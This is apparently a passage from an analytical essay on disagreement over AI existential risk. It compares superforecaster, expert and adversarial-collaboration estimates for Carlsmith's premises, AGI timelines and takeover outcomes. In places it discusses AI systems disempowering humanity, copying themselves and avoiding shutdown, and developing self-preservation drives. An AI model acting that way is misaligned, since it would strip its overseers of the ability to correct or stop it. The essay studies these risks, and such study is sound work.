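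Carlsmith didn't move far towards the group's estimates either. The written arguments he had read so far hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people putting the risk lower than he did. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own estimate, reasoning that low numbers from the superforecasters should make him less confident if high ones would have made him more so.

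### Where the twenty-one disagreed

Working alone, the superforecasters gave overall estimates from zero to 15%. The lowest estimate above zero was 0.000002%, so the highest was 7.5 million times as high. That ratio is larger than the original reviewers' ratio, even though Good Judgment's forecasters all had good records.

Eighteen superforecasters gave a single figure above zero for every premise. In the variance calculation used earlier for the reviewers, High-Impact Failures accounts for 42% of this group's spread, Disempowerment for 34%, Catastrophe for 22%, and the first three premises together for only 2%. Two people whose probabilities multiply to a tiny number strongly affect this result, but without them the last three premises still account for about 80%. Incentives contributes almost nothing with or without them, so differences over "strong incentives" can't explain much of the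 group's spread.

Two forecasters who were both certain that Alignment Difficulty would hold disagreed sharply about High-Impact Failures. One gave a 100% chance of a trillion dollars of damage, and the other gave 0.001%. It's hard to think of two reasonable readings of the premise that would lead to estimates 100,000 times apart.

Differing interpretations are more likely to have affected the Catastrophe estimates. Nine of the twenty-one superforecasters gave at least 95%, eight gave 20% or less, and only four fell in between. The two groups may have understood the question differently, or they may have disagreed about what makes a future valuable. Carlsmith thought the premise was substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics, which made him even less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on it. Nobody working alone gave a figure between 20% and 50%, so the final median of 40% may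 not have been a typical view. A few new forecasters or changes of mind could also move the median a long way, because the two groups' estimates were so far apart.

Some forecasters may have missed the word "conditional". One gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall, but their six figures multiply to 0.007%. Another gave 40%, 15% and 10% for the same premises and 15% overall, but their six figures multiply to 0.4%. Like Anonymous 2, both may have been giving the chance that each outcome would happen at all. Alternatively, they may have understood the form and made a separate direct estimate at the end, which the form asked them to compare with the product.

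If it was a misreading, it made one person's product about 700 times smaller than their overall estimate. It would also have lowered the group's medians for the later premises, which may partly explain why the final medians multiply to less than the 1% the group stated.

Two more forecasters each answered a single question with two numbers. One gave "<.5% or 5%" for Catastrophe. The other gave "20% or around 0%" for the overall risk, having already given 20% for Catastrophe, so the higher figure may assume that the first five premises are true. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, uses a die to show how easily one question can produce two answers. You know that one of the six sides has a star, and three others might. One in six is a reasonable answer if someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, but so is four in six if they ask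 whether a star *could* come up.

### One forecaster, two definitions

One of the AI experts answered the whole form twice, using two definitions of strategic awareness. This is the only known case of someone answering Carlsmith's questions under two labelled definitions, and such answers can help separate the effect of interpretation from that of beliefs. Carlsmith averaged the two sets of answers because they had been distorting the group's median. The averages are 91.5% for Timelines, 89% for Incentives, 49% for Alignment Difficulty, 0.054% for High-Impact Failures, 29% for Disempowerment and 78% for Catastrophe.

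These averages still limit how far apart the two answers could be, because probabilities must lie between 0% and 100%. For Timelines to average 91.5%, both answers must have been at least 83%, so changing the definition changed this person's Timelines figure by at most a factor of 1.2. By comparison, the original reviewers' clear figures for the same premise ranged from 10% to 90%.

The forecaster's answer for High-Impact Failures can't have been above about 0.11% under either definition. Even if the forecaster had been certain of the other five premises, the product would have been at least 45 times lower than Carlsmith's 5%. So the choice between these two definitions can't explain why this forecaster was so much more optimistic than Carlsmith.

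The definitions may still have made a large difference in relative terms. Answers of 0.1% and 0.008% would also average 0.054%, and they differ by a factor of more than 12. One person's answers also don't show how much the definition mattered to anyone else. A forecaster who thought trillion-dollar failures were likely could have given answers that were further apart.

### APS systems and general intelligence

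Good Judgment also asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. AGI usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, but definitions vary a lot. The superforecasters' final median probabilities were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. By comparison, they had given an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070.

These figures can both be right, because an AI that was brilliant at hacking and strategy but useless at most other jobs could be an APS system without being AGI. But if every AGI would also be an APS system, the figures imply that in at least half of the futures where APS systems are feasible by 2070, there is no AGI by then. Carlsmith accepted that the two thresholds were different but left open whether the difference justified so large a gap.

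The gap gives us a rough idea of how much one kind of misreading would change an estimate. Someone who shared the group's forecasts but read "APS system" as "AGI" would answer 40% for Timelines instead of 80%. That factor of two is much smaller than the ninefold range among the original reviewers, and part of it should cancel out in the later premises.

Different definitions of AGI can matter more. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, another set of superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by the same date, defined as world economic output in some year being more than 15% above its previous record. The first figure is 3.4 times the second, though people often treat the two milestones as similar. Comparing the 13% with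 Good Judgment's 40% is harder, because this group answered several months earlier and AI advanced quickly in between.

A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), deals with the vagueness by having an expert panel judge whether AGI has arrived. Most of the panel must agree that AI meets a detailed definition, which includes costing no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The two groups now nearly agree about timing when they use the same definition and judges.

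Good Judgment's group also estimated the risk from AGI directly. If AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity will have gone extinct or had its potential drastically curtailed because people lost control of AGI. Multiplying this by their 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 2.4%. Their stated probability for Carlsmith's six premises together was 1%, and multiplying their medians for the individual premises gives 0.2%. The 2.4% figure covers a broader event, which doesn't require strong incentives or a trillion dollars of damage first, and its deadline is 130 years later. The three figures span a factor of 12, but each could be mistaken for the group's estimate of the same AI risk.

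### When the definition is a number

If vague definitions caused most disagreement about AI risk, precise definitions should remove much of it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, defined "extinction" as a human population below 5,000 and "catastrophe" as the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. According to Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive reasons. The 13% and 3.8% above come from a survey after this tournament.

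| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

Each group's answer changed with the definition, by a factor of four for the experts and nearly six for the superforecasters. But the experts' figure was several times higher under either definition. It's hard to attribute this gap to wording, though people could still disagree about when AI has "caused" a death.

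The estimates also depended on the time horizon. In the later survey, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, and 3% by 2200.

### Do the experts know the concepts?

People might also disagree because some have never come across the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academic machine learning researchers, and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard of it but knew nothing more. People more familiar with the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

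The correlation was only −0.23, though, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Even that may not be cause and effect, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, and Field's sample included safety researchers who both knew the terms and were worried. Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied, so the sample may be unusual in other ways.

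Respondents could also agree with an idea without knowing the term for it. Most didn't know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. A survey that asked only about the phrase would have overstated how much they disagreed with the safety researchers.

Field gave everyone the same definition of AGI, as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists. The respondents still fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other seeing it as an agent that they can't. Field concluded that some of their disagreement comes from different ideas of what AI is. He also randomly assigned each person one of four short texts, including a dramatic one that Aschenbrenner wrote after his review and a news article that didn't mention existential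 risk. None of the texts clearly changed people's minds.

### Eight weeks of argument

A short text may not be enough. One participant in the 2022 tournament complained that their group had hardly argued at all. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagreed. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

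The organisers chose eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online and held calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates.

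The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 170, but the debate did not cause all of that change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the response of governments and the public to AI.

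Rosenberg and colleagues found that both sides could summarise most of the other's best arguments. The sceptics' summary left out at least one, as a commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed. The concerned group had argued, much as Soares had, that human survival would need many things to go right. Still, unfamiliarity with the arguments is a poor explanation for disagreement between people who have spent 80 hours on the subject. Such stubbornness is not unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects said that anyone had changed their beliefs, while 41% gave complicated answers.

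The definition of existential catastrophe was much stricter than Carlsmith's. It required extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Billions of people living permanently under the control of machines wouldn't count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people commonly include such permanent disempowerment in "doom". One concerned participant lowered their forecast partly because they had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, which reflects how they classified outcomes more than a lower estimate of the danger.

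On a different question, whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median sceptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant gave 32%. The ratio between the two groups' medians fell from 170 to 32, which suggests that the difficulty of killing the last survivors was part of the disagreement. But the gap in percentage points grew from about 20 to 31.

The groups' estimates were closest when the organisers extended the deadline to a thousand years and widened the outcomes to include a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Because both the deadline and the outcomes changed, we can't tell how much each change narrowed the gap. Other answers suggest that timing was important. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (90%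 and 88%). But the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The groups understood the 2100 deadline in the same way but disagreed about what would happen before it.

Even the best cruxes were expected to reduce disagreement only slightly. One of the strongest was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

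Some ambiguity remained despite careful drafting. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong found several definitions confusing and thought that one criterion was much harder for an AI to meet than those listed with it. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that people may also imagine different events when they answer the same question. If asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who already fears AI may imagine it defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless case that meets the criteria only on a technicality.
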